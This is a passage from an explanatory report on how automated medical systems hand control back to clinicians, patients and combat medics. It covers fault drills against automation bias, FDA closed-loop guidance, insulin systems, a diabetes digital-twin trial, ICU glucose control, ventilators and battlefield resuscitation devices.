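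In drills that address complacency, an instructor makes the twin propose a wrong dose, blocks it from reaching the patient, and checks whether the nurse notices. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Occasional planned errors might therefore keep people alert. They could also do harm, since *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which trust collapsed after people saw errors, even though the system was performing as expected. A nurse who has just been through a drill might override the next correct dose.

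Rotating duties is meant to limit fatigue and keep people in practice. For example, a nurse could supervise the twin for an hour and then treat patients by hand. But each change of supervisor brings in someone who has not followed the case, so rotation could reduce fatigue while worsening situational awareness. None of the trials described here tested fault drills or rotation, so the support for both comes from reasoning and indirect evidence.

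### Measuring the person who will be called

A designer needs values of m and s for the people who will answer the alarm, measured at the hours when it will sound. Estimating m to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 96 wrong actions. If the twin is wrong 1% of the time, collecting that many would take about 9,600 decisions, and nobody could count the wrong actions that went unnoticed. Injecting faults solves both problems, because the tester doesn't have to wait for wrong actions and knows which ones they are. Inserting right actions that look suspicious would measure s in the same way.

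The tests should resemble ordinary work as closely as possible. In the trials with doctors in Pakistan, half of the cases came with wrong advice, and people who see errors that often have more reason to check carefully than people who see one in a hundred cases. A few test cases spread over many shifts, including nights and busy periods, would give a more realistic figure than an afternoon in a simulator.

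Suppose a designer measures rested nurses, finds the careful reviewer's error rates and sets the threshold at 3.7%. At the end of a night shift, the same nurses perform like the hurried reviewer, missing 50% of errors and spoiling 10% of right actions. The twin calls one of them about an action with a 10% chance of being wrong. Without the call, the expected loss would be 0.10L. With the tired nurse, it is 0.05L from missed errors, 0.09L from spoiled right actions and 0.01L from the interruption, for a total of 0.15L, or 50% more than without the call.

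The hospital could raise the threshold to 18% at night, but the twin would then act alone on decisions with up to an 18% chance of error. If the stakes are too high for that, the hospital needs shorter shifts or a second nurse, so that the person who answers is as reliable as the original threshold requires.

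## When do medical devices hand control back to patients and clinicians?

A hospital chooses who answers an alarm, but the manufacturer decides when the alarm sounds, what the device does until someone arrives, and what the screen shows that person. Most of the evidence about the manufacturer's choices comes from closed-loop medical devices. Two systems, one for people with diabetes at home and one for intensive care, also keep a model of the individual patient. They come closer to the strict definition of a digital twin, although a person still influences what they do.

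### A loose sensor

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is non-binding. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and manufacturers can satisfy the law in another way. The agency also asks makers of devices that use machine learning, as many digital twins do, to discuss their designs and test plans with it separately.

The blood-pressure pump from earlier sections, again with invented numbers, shows how the recommendations fit together. Before it starts running automatically, the pump checks its entrance criteria, the information it needs about the patient and its own state. The nurse might have to enter the patient's weight, the target pressure and any other drugs that affect blood pressure. The pump also has limits on what it can deliver. The FDA suggests that a limit on the total dose should include drug the body has not yet responded to. Otherwise a device can keep adding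 more while earlier doses are still taking effect.

If a patient turns over at night and disconnects the pressure sensor that guides a drug pump, the pump enters a fallback mode. In the FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the device alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined rate. That is usually safer than stopping the drug, but the fixed rate is right only while the patient's needs stay the same.

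When the nurse arrives, the pump should show its exit criteria, the information a person needs to take over safely. The FDA recommends showing why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug the patient has received and how their vital signs have changed. Without that history, the nurse would see a steady dose and might not realise that the pump had doubled it in the hour before the cable came off. The fallback mode should also not interfere if the nurse wants to treat the patient by hand.

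Suppose the nurse gives 3 mg by hand, reconnects the cable and restarts automatic operation. The pump has an hourly limit of 10 mg and has delivered 6 mg in the past hour. If it has no record of the nurse's dose, it could deliver another 4 mg and bring the total to 13 mg. The FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user for any treatment given by hand before automatic operation resumes.

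The agency also wants manufacturers to verify that users can respond to a fallback mode and carry out the expected tasks, given their reaction time, training and access to the controls. If the instructions rely on a user to recognise danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is adequate protection. In the earlier example, a busy nurse took 145 seconds to take over. If the fixed dose keeps the patient safe for only 120 seconds, a warning in the manual is not enough, and the manufacturer needs an earlier alarm or a better fallback dose.

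### How an insulin system chooses a dose

Automated insulin delivery is the most widely used example of a medical device handing control back to a person. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a pump delivers insulin, and software connects the two. According to *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, the Omnipod 5's software receives a reading every five minutes and sets a very small dose based on current and projected glucose. Most systems are "hybrid" closed loops, in which the wearer still has to enter a dose for each meal.

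The projection is necessary because insulin acts for hours. Suppose the wearer's glucose is 180 mg/dL, they have 2 units of insulin still working, and each unit will lower their glucose by 40 mg/dL. Their glucose is heading for 100, so they need no more insulin. Someone who reacted to the 180 alone would add insulin and cause low blood sugar.

Insulin delivery systems differ in how closely their calculations fit the wearer. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* compares several that were in use around 2021. CamAPS FX starts from the wearer's weight and total daily insulin, then learns their overall needs, their daily pattern and their response to meals. It uses model predictive control: the software simulates the effect of different doses, picks the one whose forecast best fits the target, delivers the first instalment and repeats the calculation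 with new data. Control-IQ also forecasts glucose, but adjusts a background rate of insulin that someone has programmed in advance. The MiniMed 670G required seven days in manual mode before automatic operation could begin, an entrance criterion in the FDA's sense.

### Leaving automatic mode

Automated insulin systems generally return to a fixed rate of insulin if they lose the sensor's signal. In the trial protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, the pump returns to its preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes of losing the sensor or the smartphone that runs the software. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, from the Austrian Diabetes Association, describes the same fallback for systems that users build from open-source software. The Association recommends frequent glucose checks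 in this mode because the pump no longer lowers the dose when glucose is low or raises it when glucose is high.

When a glucose reading is missing, stopping insulin would be more dangerous than continuing it. Avari, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* that people who use pumps usually take no long-acting insulin. An interruption can therefore quickly lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A pause of up to an hour is safe, so the trial protocol suspends insulin when the sensor reads 77 mg/dL or less or when glucose is falling fast. A device with only one fallback mode would respond wrongly to either missing readings or low ones, because it should continue insulin in the first case and suspend it in the second.

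Some systems also hand back control when they are working but glucose stays out of range. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a crossover trial of two insulins in the older MiniMed 670G, recorded why the device left automatic mode. The table shows the combined exits for both insulins.

| Reason for leaving automatic mode | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour or 250 mg/dL for 3 hours | 359 | 30% |
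| Insulin at its automatic maximum for too long | 194 | 16% |
| Insulin at its automatic minimum for too long | 144 | 12% |
| User switched automatic mode off | 171 | 14% |
| User suspended the pump | 9 | 1% |
| Unidentified | 317 | 27% |

At least 58% of the exits were hand-backs, and about 15% were overrides. The device could deliver insulin at its maximum rate for four hours, then switched to a safe fixed rate for an hour and a half before leaving automatic mode. This limit makes sense because prolonged high glucose can mean that the tube under the skin has failed, which more automatic insulin cannot fix. But it returns control to wearers when their glucose is hardest to manage, and some people stopped using automatic mode because of frequent exits.

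With the faster insulin, exits for high glucose fell from 217 to 142, although exits for maximum delivery rose from 90 to 104. Better treatment can therefore reduce hand-backs even if the threshold stays the same. The 670G's successor, the 780G, also gives automatic correction doses, which should bring down some high readings before they cause an exit.

### Illness, surgery and scans

In hospital, the wearer may be too ill to take over, and the ward staff may never have seen the device. Professional bodies have given opposite advice on whether to leave automatic mode on by default. Avari and colleagues, writing for British diabetes societies in 2024, told hospitals to switch closed-loop systems to manual mode unless the diabetes team advises otherwise. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues,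 2026) recommends keeping automatic mode on for patients who are not critically ill and can manage the system safely.

| Situation | Avari and colleagues, UK | Olsen and colleagues, international |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ward stay | Manual mode by default | Automatic mode by default |
| Confusion or reduced consciousness | Stop the pump | Stop the pump, except under anaesthesia |
| Ketoacidosis | Stop the pump and give insulin into a vein | Stop the pump |
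| Surgery with no more than one missed meal | Pump can continue, in automatic mode if the patient is well | Automatic mode can continue |
| Longer surgery | Insulin into a vein | Insulin into a vein |
| MRI scan | Remove the pump and most sensors | Remove the pump and any metal tube; follow the maker's advice on the sensor |
| CT scan | Remove the devices or cover them with a lead shield | Follow the maker's advice |

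The British argument for manual mode is that an ill person's need for insulin can change rapidly from day to day. For example, steroids can cause severe insulin resistance, and vomiting upsets the balance between food and insulin. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, supports this concern, finding current systems less reliable when meals, exercise, illness and stress overlap.

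Newer evidence supports automatic mode. Olsen and colleagues cite three randomised trials in hospital patients, in which automated delivery raised the share of time with glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with usual treatment. Three of the British guideline's seven authors also signed the international statement, and the British group that issued the guideline endorsed it, so the difference between the two documents looks more like a change of mind than a continuing disagreement. However, most patients in those trials had type 2 diabetes. *Hospital diabetes management (Update 2026)* (2026), an Austrian guideline that also favours automatic mode, notes that there is little evidence for type 1, in which an interruption to insulin is especially dangerous.

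Both defaults also depend on who is available to keep adjusting the dose in manual mode or to notice when automatic mode stops working. Avari and colleagues report a survey of 42 organisations running 104 British hospitals. All had specialist staff who knew the technology during weekday working hours, but only 54% had them at weekends. A rule that switches every patient to manual mode on a Saturday could therefore hand control to people who perform like the hurried reviewer. Automatic mode now seems the better default for a stable patient who manages the system well at home. The two guidelines differ much less for a deteriorating patient. *Diabetes and technology*, which advises general physicians, recommends manual mode for anyone who is unwell with ketosis, and intravenous insulin for anyone critically ill.

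Whether to use automated insulin delivery during surgery is less settled than the table suggests. Olsen and colleagues cite a study of 45 patients having operations of more than two hours, in which automated delivery improved glucose control without adverse events. They still recommend intravenous insulin for long or complex operations, which is reasonable because one small study of people without type 1 diabetes can't rule out rare harms. *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* also calls for more experience before automatic mode becomes routine in surgery. If the pump stays on, the anaesthetist needs access to it to suspend or disconnect it.

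If staff suspect the sensor is wrong, they compare it with a finger-prick test. Olsen and colleagues recommend recalibrating the sensor when the two readings differ by more than 20%, or by more than 20 mg/dL if the sensor reads below 100 mg/dL, and replacing or abandoning it if the gap persists. In the meantime, staff should act on the lower reading to avoid giving too much insulin. For example, if the sensor reads 150 mg/dL and the finger-prick test reads 110, they should treat the patient's glucose as 110. But in automatic mode the pump still responds to the sensor's 150, so staff also have to correct the sensor or take the pump out of automatic mode.

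Returning to automatic mode also requires care, because a patient who has switched to injections may have long-acting insulin in their body for most of a day. Olsen and colleagues recommend waiting until the insulin's effect has largely worn off, for example 22 hours after the last injection, because the software could otherwise underestimate how much insulin the patient needs the following day. This is the same problem as the nurse's unrecorded 3 mg, but here it can be solved by waiting.

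### A twin that retunes the pump

In a trial at the University of Virginia, the pump kept adjusting insulin by itself every few minutes, while the wearer and a digital twin worked on the settings that guided those adjustments. This differs from the earlier examples, in which the person and the software took turns controlling the same dose.

The trial, led by Boris Kovatchev, enrolled 72 adults with type 1 diabetes who used the Control-IQ system. Software modelled each person's metabolism from their data and every two weeks produced new settings, such as the background insulin rate and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. Participants could first replay their data with different settings to see how their glucose would probably have changed. The University of Virginia's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* (2025) describes the technology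 as optimising the insulin system. The trial's registration record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)*, calls the changes "auto suggestions", which implies a human in the loop for the settings.

Over the six-month study, time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 72% to 77%, an increase of about 72 minutes a day. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the preceding months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Myshko (2025) reports in *Digital Twin Technology Enhances Blood Sugar Control in Type 1 Diabetes* that both changes were statistically significant and that the risk of low blood sugar did not increase. One person dropped out for unrelated reasons, and there were no adverse events.

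Every participant spent two weeks with their usual system, four weeks with extra graphs and statistics but no twin, and 16 weeks with the twin, so there was no separate comparison group. Half went through these stages in that order and half in reverse. According to Myshko, the extra information alone was no better than the usual system. This suggests that the gain did not come simply from paying closer attention to the data.

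The comparison has weaknesses. Everyone knew which stage they were in, and the stage with the twin was four times as long as the one with information alone. The improvement also lasted for up to six weeks after researchers switched the twin off. For the half of participants who started with the twin, those six weeks covered both of the other stages, so only the other half provided a clean comparison. Because participants received the new settings and the simulator together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

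People with poorer glucose control at the start seem to have gained most. The University of Virginia's *Center for Diabetes Technology Researchers Highlight Human-Machine Collaboration for Diabetes Management* (2026) reports HbA1c reductions of up to 1.2 percentage points among those with higher starting levels. Some of that could be chance, since unusually high measurements tend to be followed by lower ones whatever the treatment.

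Even so, this is rare evidence from a twin that affected real patients' treatment. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management* (Sarani Rad, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies and found that human oversight was rare and that most testing used old records or simulations. The Virginia design also gives people enough time for their task. They can spend an evening considering new settings, and a mistake in the simulator harms no one.

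### Choosing a dose by its risk

STAR, short for Stochastic Targeted, is a system for controlling glucose in intensive care, where severe illness often raises it even in people without diabetes. STAR recommends a treatment and a nurse gives it, so there is a human in the loop. According to *Risk and reward*, the calculation works as follows:

1. From the patient's recent glucose, insulin and feeding, the software estimates their insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly their body responds to insulin.
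2. A second model, built from the records of many patients, forecasts how that sensitivity might change over the next one to three hours.
3. For each possible treatment, the software converts the 5th to 95th percentile of future sensitivity into a range of future glucose.
4. It adjusts the treatment so that the risk of glucose below 4.4 mmol/L (79 mg/dL) is 5%.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 160 mg/dL and the nurse is considering 3 units of insulin. The forecast range is 95 to 140 after one hour, so the dose is acceptable. After three hours, the range is 65 to 150, which falls well below the lower limit of 79. If the nurse wants to wait three hours before the next measurement, STAR has to recommend less insulin. A busy nurse can therefore measure less often, but the patient's glucose will take longer to come down.

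The system may make 12 recommendations a day. If each carried the maximum 5% risk and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one low result in a day would be 46%. But a result counts as low below 79 mg/dL, which is above the usual definition of low blood sugar, so crossing that limit is a warning and often does no harm.

The early trials were small. Evans, Shaw and colleagues (2011), in *Pilot proof of concept clinical trials of Stochastic Targeted (STAR) glycemic control*, treated seven patients for a total of 660 hours, with the glucose limit at 4.0 mmol/L. Fisk, Le Compte and colleagues (2012), in *Pilot trial of STAR in the medical ICU*, treated 13 patients and added firm limits on the treatment that protect the patient even when the forecast is wrong. Injected insulin could not exceed 6 units an hour or rise by more than 2 units at a time, and feeding could not fall below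 30% of the goal.

In Belgium, *STAR-Liège* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 patients for whom STAR set both insulin and feeding with 15 for whom it set insulin and clinicians chose the feeding. The paper concluded that glucose control was better when the software set both. *Nutrition delivery of a model-based ICU glycaemic control system* describes STAR as safe and effective in several intensive care units. But the engineer Geoffrey Chase is an author of all three trials above, so trials by independent groups would be more convincing.

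The 5% limit also holds only if the nurse gives the recommended treatment and measures again on time. A nurse who gives a one-hour dose and returns after three hours takes a risk the software did not calculate. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log the number of clinician interventions. A similar log for STAR could record each departure from the advice, the reason and the next glucose reading, which would show whether nurses were correcting errors or overriding sound advice.

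### Ventilators and anaesthesia

Automated ventilation leaves more to the machine. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators, uses the patient's blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide to adjust the size and rate of breaths, the pressure that keeps the lungs open, and the oxygen level, breath by breath. Clinicians keep some control. Under the trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, they start the mode once the first blood test is available, and they limit the pressure to between 5 and 12 cm of water and the oxygen to between 30% and 100%.

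The machine uses exhaled carbon dioxide as a substitute for the level in the blood. If a blood test differs from the exhaled reading by 5 mm Hg or more, clinicians adjust the machine's carbon dioxide target. They can also change the oxygen target. If a patient needs more than 12 cm H2O of pressure, which is the most the machine is allowed to give, a clinician has to decide whether to raise the limit or take over.

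The results so far are modest. In *Effect of automated versus conventional ventilation on mechanical power of ventilation*, a randomised crossover trial, critically ill patients spent three hours in automatic mode and three on conventional ventilation. The researchers measured mechanical power, the energy the ventilator transfers to the lungs each minute, because high values may injure the lungs. Automatic mode did not reduce mechanical power overall, but it did in passive patients, who were making no effort to breathe, mainly by giving fewer breaths. One explanation for the difference is that the machine has full control only when the patient is passive. The trial took place in four intensive care units where, according to *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, all the staff involved had qualified to use the mode. Three hours of measurements can't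 show whether patients recover sooner or how often staff have to take over in routine care.

In closed-loop anaesthesia, a machine adjusts an anaesthetic gas according to the amount the patient exhales, or an injected drug according to the electrical activity of their brain. FDA guidance lists both as examples of devices it covers, but this doesn't mean the agency has approved any particular product. Putting a patient to sleep, keeping them asleep and waking them may each need a separate control program. The agency recommends defining entrance and exit criteria for every switch between programs and showing them to the user, so that an anaesthetist doesn't mistake one phase for another.

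During surgery, electric scalpels, muscle relaxants and drugs that raise blood pressure can disturb the brain signal the sensor measures. If the software misclassified the disturbance as a sign of waking, it would give more anaesthetic to a patient who was already deeply asleep. That would be a reason to stop automatic dose changes until the signal is clean again, and for the anaesthetist to judge the depth of sleep by other means.

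A second closed loop makes it harder for an anaesthetist to take over, because it can mask an overdose of anaesthetic. Many anaesthetics lower blood pressure, and a machine that also controls pressure may compensate with a drug that raises it. The anaesthetist is already in the room and can notice an alarm within seconds, but may turn off the wrong drug first if the display shows only the pressure.

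## How has automated battlefield resuscitation changed the medic's role?

An anaesthetist beside the patient can take over from an automated system within seconds, but a wounded soldier may have only a combat medic, who has other casualties to treat and no training in intensive care. The first automated resuscitation systems had a person approve every dose, and later ones have the person supervise. One US programme now plans to have a machine make the medical decisions and leave the manual work to the medic.

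Most of these systems are closed-loop devices that react to the patient without modelling the patient, so they are related to digital twins but are not twins themselves. Nearly all the results come from tests on anaesthetised pigs or laboratory simulators. These tests can show whether a controller keeps blood pressure steady, but not whether a busy medic would notice if it failed.

### Hours from a surgeon

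Military medicine has long relied on the "golden hour", the first 60 minutes after an injury, when a helicopter could usually bring the casualty to a surgeon. In *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)*, a set of slides for a military health conference, Johnson (2026) argues that the journey can take hours or days against a well-armed enemy.

Many casualties cannot wait that long. *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025), a call for proposals from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, reports that an estimated 24% of battlefield deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable. Torso bleeding that direct pressure cannot stop contributed to 60% of those deaths.

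Until a surgeon can operate, someone has to keep the casualty's blood pressure up. Fluid raises it by refilling the blood vessels, but too much can build up in the lungs. Drugs called vasopressors raise it by tightening the vessels, but too high a dose can starve tissues of blood. The right mix keeps changing as the patient bleeds and responds to treatment. This is hard to manage even in a hospital. *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation* (Patel, Goenaga-Diaz and colleagues, 2022) cites studies of hospital patients on vasopressors whose average blood pressure was below 60 mmHg for 6% to 11% of the time.

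### From approving doses to supervising them

PACC-MAN is a system of sensors, software and pumps that gives fluid and vasopressors. From 2015 to 2018, according to Johnson, one of its developers, the software recommended an action and waited for a person to press a button. Under this consent rule, treatment could go no faster than the person reacted. Since 2018 the software has adjusted treatment by itself within set limits, and the medic or doctor intervenes only when its logic contradicts their clinical judgement.

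Patel and colleagues tested an automatic version on pigs. They drained 30% of each pig's blood, blocked its main artery with a balloon for 30 minutes, then returned the blood and removed the balloon. The injury leaves the animal with enough blood but a pressure that keeps falling. The software then aimed for an average pressure of 60 to 70 mmHg, using these rules:

| Average pressure over the last minute | What the software did |
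|---|---|
| Above 70 mmHg | Reduced the vasopressor norepinephrine |
| 60 to 70 mmHg | Nothing, unless the norepinephrine dose was high and the pressure in the large veins was low |
| 50 to 59 mmHg | Gave a test dose of fluid, then favoured fluid if the pressure rose by at least 5 mmHg and norepinephrine if it did not |
| Below 50 mmHg | Gave fluid and increased norepinephrine at the same time |

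The pressure was in the target range for 77% of the 255 minutes of treatment and too low for 15%, mostly in the first hour. These figures cover only five of the eight pigs. The researchers excluded one pig because of an error with the pump rates and two that died, one early on after problems with the injury procedure and one during the automated treatment. The averages leave out some of the cases where a supervisor would have mattered most.

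The software intervened about 8.5 times an hour per casualty. Under the old consent rule, a medic with one casualty would have had to approve an intervention about every seven minutes, and a medic with four would have had less than two minutes between requests. This is the best argument for supervision by exception, since a medic who spends the whole journey approving interventions can't also bandage wounds.

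*Precision Automated Critical Care Management* (Ganapathy, Patel and colleagues, 2023) compared the original rules with a refined set in 12 pigs. The refined software gave smaller doses of fluid and capped the total for each episode of low blood pressure. It also considered urine output and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The software added a second vasopressor if norepinephrine exceeded 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and stopped that drug once norepinephrine fell below 0.2.

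The refined rules cut the typical amount of fluid from 67.5 to 37.5 mL per kilogram, or from about 4.7 to 2.6 litres for a 70 kg patient, without reducing the time in the target range. (The paper's abstract gives 26.9 instead of 37.5, apparently by mistake, since the results section and Johnson's slides both give 37.5.) Using less fluid matters to a medic who carries it in a rucksack, but the typical norepinephrine dose roughly doubled. That difference was not statistically clear, though with six pigs in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real increase.

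The software controlled all the treatment in this experiment, but laboratory staff still maintained the anaesthesia, kept the pumps supplied and collected blood and urine. In the field, much of that work would fall to the medic, who would no longer choose doses but would have to restock the machine and collect some of the data it uses.

Johnson and two other members of the team co-founded Certus Critical Care, a company in the field, and all three co-wrote both pig studies. Trials by independent groups would therefore add a good deal to the evidence.

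### "Do I need to override?"

PACC-MAN's first display was a black screen of streaming numbers that only an engineer could understand. Johnson says the new one shows providers what they want to know: the patient's current condition, what the algorithm is doing, and whether they need to override it. It has green, yellow and red zones, trends from the last 30 minutes, the algorithm's reasons, and a timestamped log of every automatic action. The provider can override the algorithm from any view with one tap.

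If the log shows three doses of fluid in 20 minutes, with the pressure rising a little less after each one, a medic can suspect a new bleed and look for it. The current pressure alone would not reveal this, since it might still be in the green zone. The display continuously shows much of what the FDA wants a closed-loop device to show when it hands back control.

A one-tap override also makes it easier for a medic to undo a correct action. Johnson reports that the fully automatic system matched the results of bedside surgeons in large-animal studies. If so, a medic without intensive-care training will probably choose doses less well than the software. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, adding a person to an AI that was better than the person at the task usually made the results worse. A medic's advantage is noticing what the sensors miss, such as a line that has come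 out of the vein, an empty fluid bag or a wound that has reopened. Training could therefore teach medics to override when they see problems like these and to be slower to override when a dose only looks odd.

The two pig studies can't show how well this division of labour works, because neither gave a medic the job of catching the software's errors. Research in people has mostly taken place in hospitals. For example, *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* describes a trial that randomised 40 intensive-care patients to automatic or standard treatment for two hours after heart surgery. Such patients have just been in a surgeon's care and have staff close by, so the trial can test how well software controls a drug in people, but not how well a medic can supervise it in a helicopter.

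### A cable comes loose

Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh took their resuscitation system, ReFit, out of the laboratory (*Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport*, 2024). They cut the livers of 15 anaesthetised pigs. Two of the three left untreated died within an hour, while all 12 treated by ReFit survived to the end of the experiment, three hours after the injury. Four of the treated pigs travelled by helicopter, two of them after a 30-minute ambulance ride.

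In each 15-minute cycle, ReFit gives treatment for five minutes, waits five for the body to respond, and spends five reassessing. Treatment starts when average pressure is below 60 mmHg or the heart rate is above 110 beats a minute. After the first blood transfusion, the software bases fluid doses on how much the pulse pressure varies as the ventilator fills and empties the lungs. If the variation is below 10%, more fluid is unlikely to help, so the pig gets none. For larger variations, the software gives 5, 8 or 10 mL per kilogram.

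As the crew moved the third transported pig out of the ambulance, the cable carrying its blood pressure signal to the computer came loose. ReFit had no alarm for this, and the team took 10 minutes to discover the fault and another 15 to restart the system. Throughout that time, the pump kept giving norepinephrine at the last dose. When the readings returned, the pressure was above the target, and ReFit reduced the dose.

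The pig came to no lasting harm, but that was partly luck. When ReFit receives no data, it keeps the norepinephrine dose constant and gives no new fluid. Most of the pigs needed continuing and often increasing support, and for a pig that was getting worse, 25 minutes at a fixed dose could have been fatal. The FDA's example of a fallback for a disconnected sensor includes both a steady dose and an alert, but ReFit had no alert. Pinsky and colleagues have since added disconnection alarms and firmer connectors.

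ReFit also leaves important decisions to whoever connects it. It treats low blood pressure caused by blood loss or relaxed vessels, but not by an injured heart or air trapped in the chest. If a medic connected a patient with trapped air, ReFit would treat the wrong problem. The patient also has to be on a ventilator, and someone has to put a catheter into an artery.

Pittsburgh's successor system, CRUISE, can work without the catheter. Poropatich (2026), in *A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion*, reports that CRUISE resuscitated every pig in a similar liver-injury experiment, in about the same time as the earlier system. But signals measured from outside the body can vanish when blood pressure is very low, and this happened in every pig, on average 8.6 minutes after the injury. A backup algorithm then gave fluids and vasopressors until the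 signals returned.

ReFit and CRUISE therefore respond to missing data in opposite ways, and either response can be wrong. Waiting is dangerous if the signal has vanished because the patient is close to death, but the backup algorithm gives unnecessary treatment if the sensor has fallen off a stable patient. A medic could often tell the difference in seconds by feeling for a pulse, so a lost signal is a good reason to call a medic even if the software has already begun to act.

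The human role in CRUISE (Cardiovascular Resuscitation Using Informed Semi-Closed Loop) is deliberate. Procyk, in *Pitt Event Hosts AI, Defense and Critical Care Experts*, an article from the university's medical school, describes it as semi-autonomous, meaning it "supports but doesn't replace human decision-making". Poropatich's slides are less clear. They describe CRUISE as both a closed loop and a decision-support system, and their account of the pig experiment includes no step at which a person approved a treatment. The experiment is therefore evidence for the algorithm, but the semi-autonomous arrangement still needs a test with people. The project's plans include an observational study in patients and a protocol for a later usability study with an Air Force medical wing in San Antonio.

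### Two controllers, one patient

A badly injured patient may need several automatic devices at once. Each normally works independently of the others, so clinicians now resolve any conflicts between them. *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2022) describes US Army software that takes over part of this job by managing a self-tightening tourniquet and a pump that gives fluid.

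The supervisor prevents conflicts between the tourniquet and the pump mainly by running them in order. Once a person starts the supervisor, it runs the tourniquet until the limb stops bleeding, because some of any fluid given earlier would leak out. It then starts the pump. Every 15 seconds after that, it checks whether the tourniquet has loosened or the average pressure has fallen below 85 mmHg, and restarts whichever device the patient needs, or both. Snider and colleagues tested it in five scenarios on a laboratory loop of pumped water with a silicone arm.

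The two devices have separate jobs, so this required coordinating them, not resolving conflicts between them. It would be harder to manage a fluid pump and a vasopressor pump that both respond to the same low blood pressure and together raise it far too high. PACC-MAN's first rules avoid this problem by having one program choose between fluid and drug. A supervisor for independent devices would need a similar rule for which one acts first, or a medic to decide.

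The fluid controller is the closest of these systems to a digital twin. It predicts how long the pressure should take to rise, then adjusts to the individual patient by comparing the prediction with what happens. If the rise takes twice as long as predicted, the controller flags a possible hidden bleed and pumps at its maximum rate. In the bench tests, that rate reached 1,200 mL a minute, which would empty a one-litre bag in 50 seconds. A possible bleed is therefore also a reason to alert the medic, who can look for the wound and decide whether this patient should get the last of the fluid. But an alert based on this test would miss slower bleeding. The controller rarely flagged a simulated bleed of 120 mL a minute, although a patient would lose a litre at that rate in just over eight minutes.

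How fast a controller should raise blood pressure is a separate choice. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (2026) tested ten vasopressor controllers on a similar simulator based on animal data. There were five designs, each with an aggressive setting meant to reach the target pressure in 4 to 6 minutes and a cautious one meant to take 7 to 10. A slow controller leaves organs short of blood for longer, but a fast one is more likely to overshoot the target, and tightening the vessels quickly can hide dangerous blood loss.

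Three of the ten reached the target quickly and held it, while some overshot and others never reached it. A setting's label is therefore a poor guide to safety, because a cautious controller that never reaches the target also harms the patient. If a sensor reads falsely low, an aggressive controller will usually raise the true pressure too high sooner than a cautious one would, leaving the medic less time to stop it.

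### Putting medics in the test

A poster from the US Army Institute of Surgical Research (USAISR, 2026) describes a study comparing medics working with closed-loop fluid control, with remote support by telemedicine, and without assistance. The plan was for nine combat medics to complete all three 30-minute arms in random order in a cramped simulated evacuation vehicle. The measures include how many tasks the medics finish, how closely they keep the casualty's systolic pressure to 100 mmHg, their workload and their trust in the technology.

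The poster reports no findings yet. The researchers expected less workload, more efficient care and positive opinions of both technologies. They scheduled data collection for summer 2026 and a full report for the autumn.

Even if those expectations prove right, the listed measures would not distinguish good delegation from complacency. A medic who never looks at the pump would finish more tasks and report less workload, and the patient would do well as long as the pump worked. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to introduce faults deliberately. With nine medics, they could detect a serious problem but not estimate an error rate precisely.

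### Twins of casualties

A true casualty twin would forecast how one wounded person would respond, and could warn a medic before the patient's blood pressure fell. Parejo Carrizales, Qazi and colleagues propose testing this idea on invented patients in *Human Digital-Twin-Style Models for Early Deterioration Prediction in Austere Trauma Care*. One model predicts each patient's risk from a single early snapshot, while a twin-style model updates the risk as data arrive. The researchers plan to compare the two models on full hospital data and on data with sparse vital signs, late laboratory results, missing readings, or a combination of these problems.

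They expect the updating model to outperform the alternatives when the data are complete, and to perform worse as the data get worse. This is still a hypothesis, but if it holds, a twin may be least reliable in the field conditions where the Army wants to use it. The proposed study would also measure calibration, on which any intervention threshold depends.

In the nearer term, the Army is interested in using digital twins for training. In *Digital Twins for a Digital World*, Kwon, Zientara and colleagues (2025) propose twins of soldiers and medics that would show what each person needs to practise. They report that the military health system lacks the infrastructure to collect and store the necessary data, and that the Pentagon is still developing its process for validating digital twins. Twins that treat casualties would face the same obstacles, and their errors could do more harm.

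### The medic as the robot's assistant

DARPA's MASH programme goes furthest in changing the medic's role. It aims for a robot that finds and stops bleeding in the abdomen or pelvis without a surgeon, and keeps it stopped for at least 48 hours. The solicitation explicitly states that the system must decide where the bleed is, how to treat it and whether to treat it at all. A quick reader could misunderstand the medic's part, because one passage mentions an autonomous system "guided by a field medic" and another says the medic provides "limited oversight and support".

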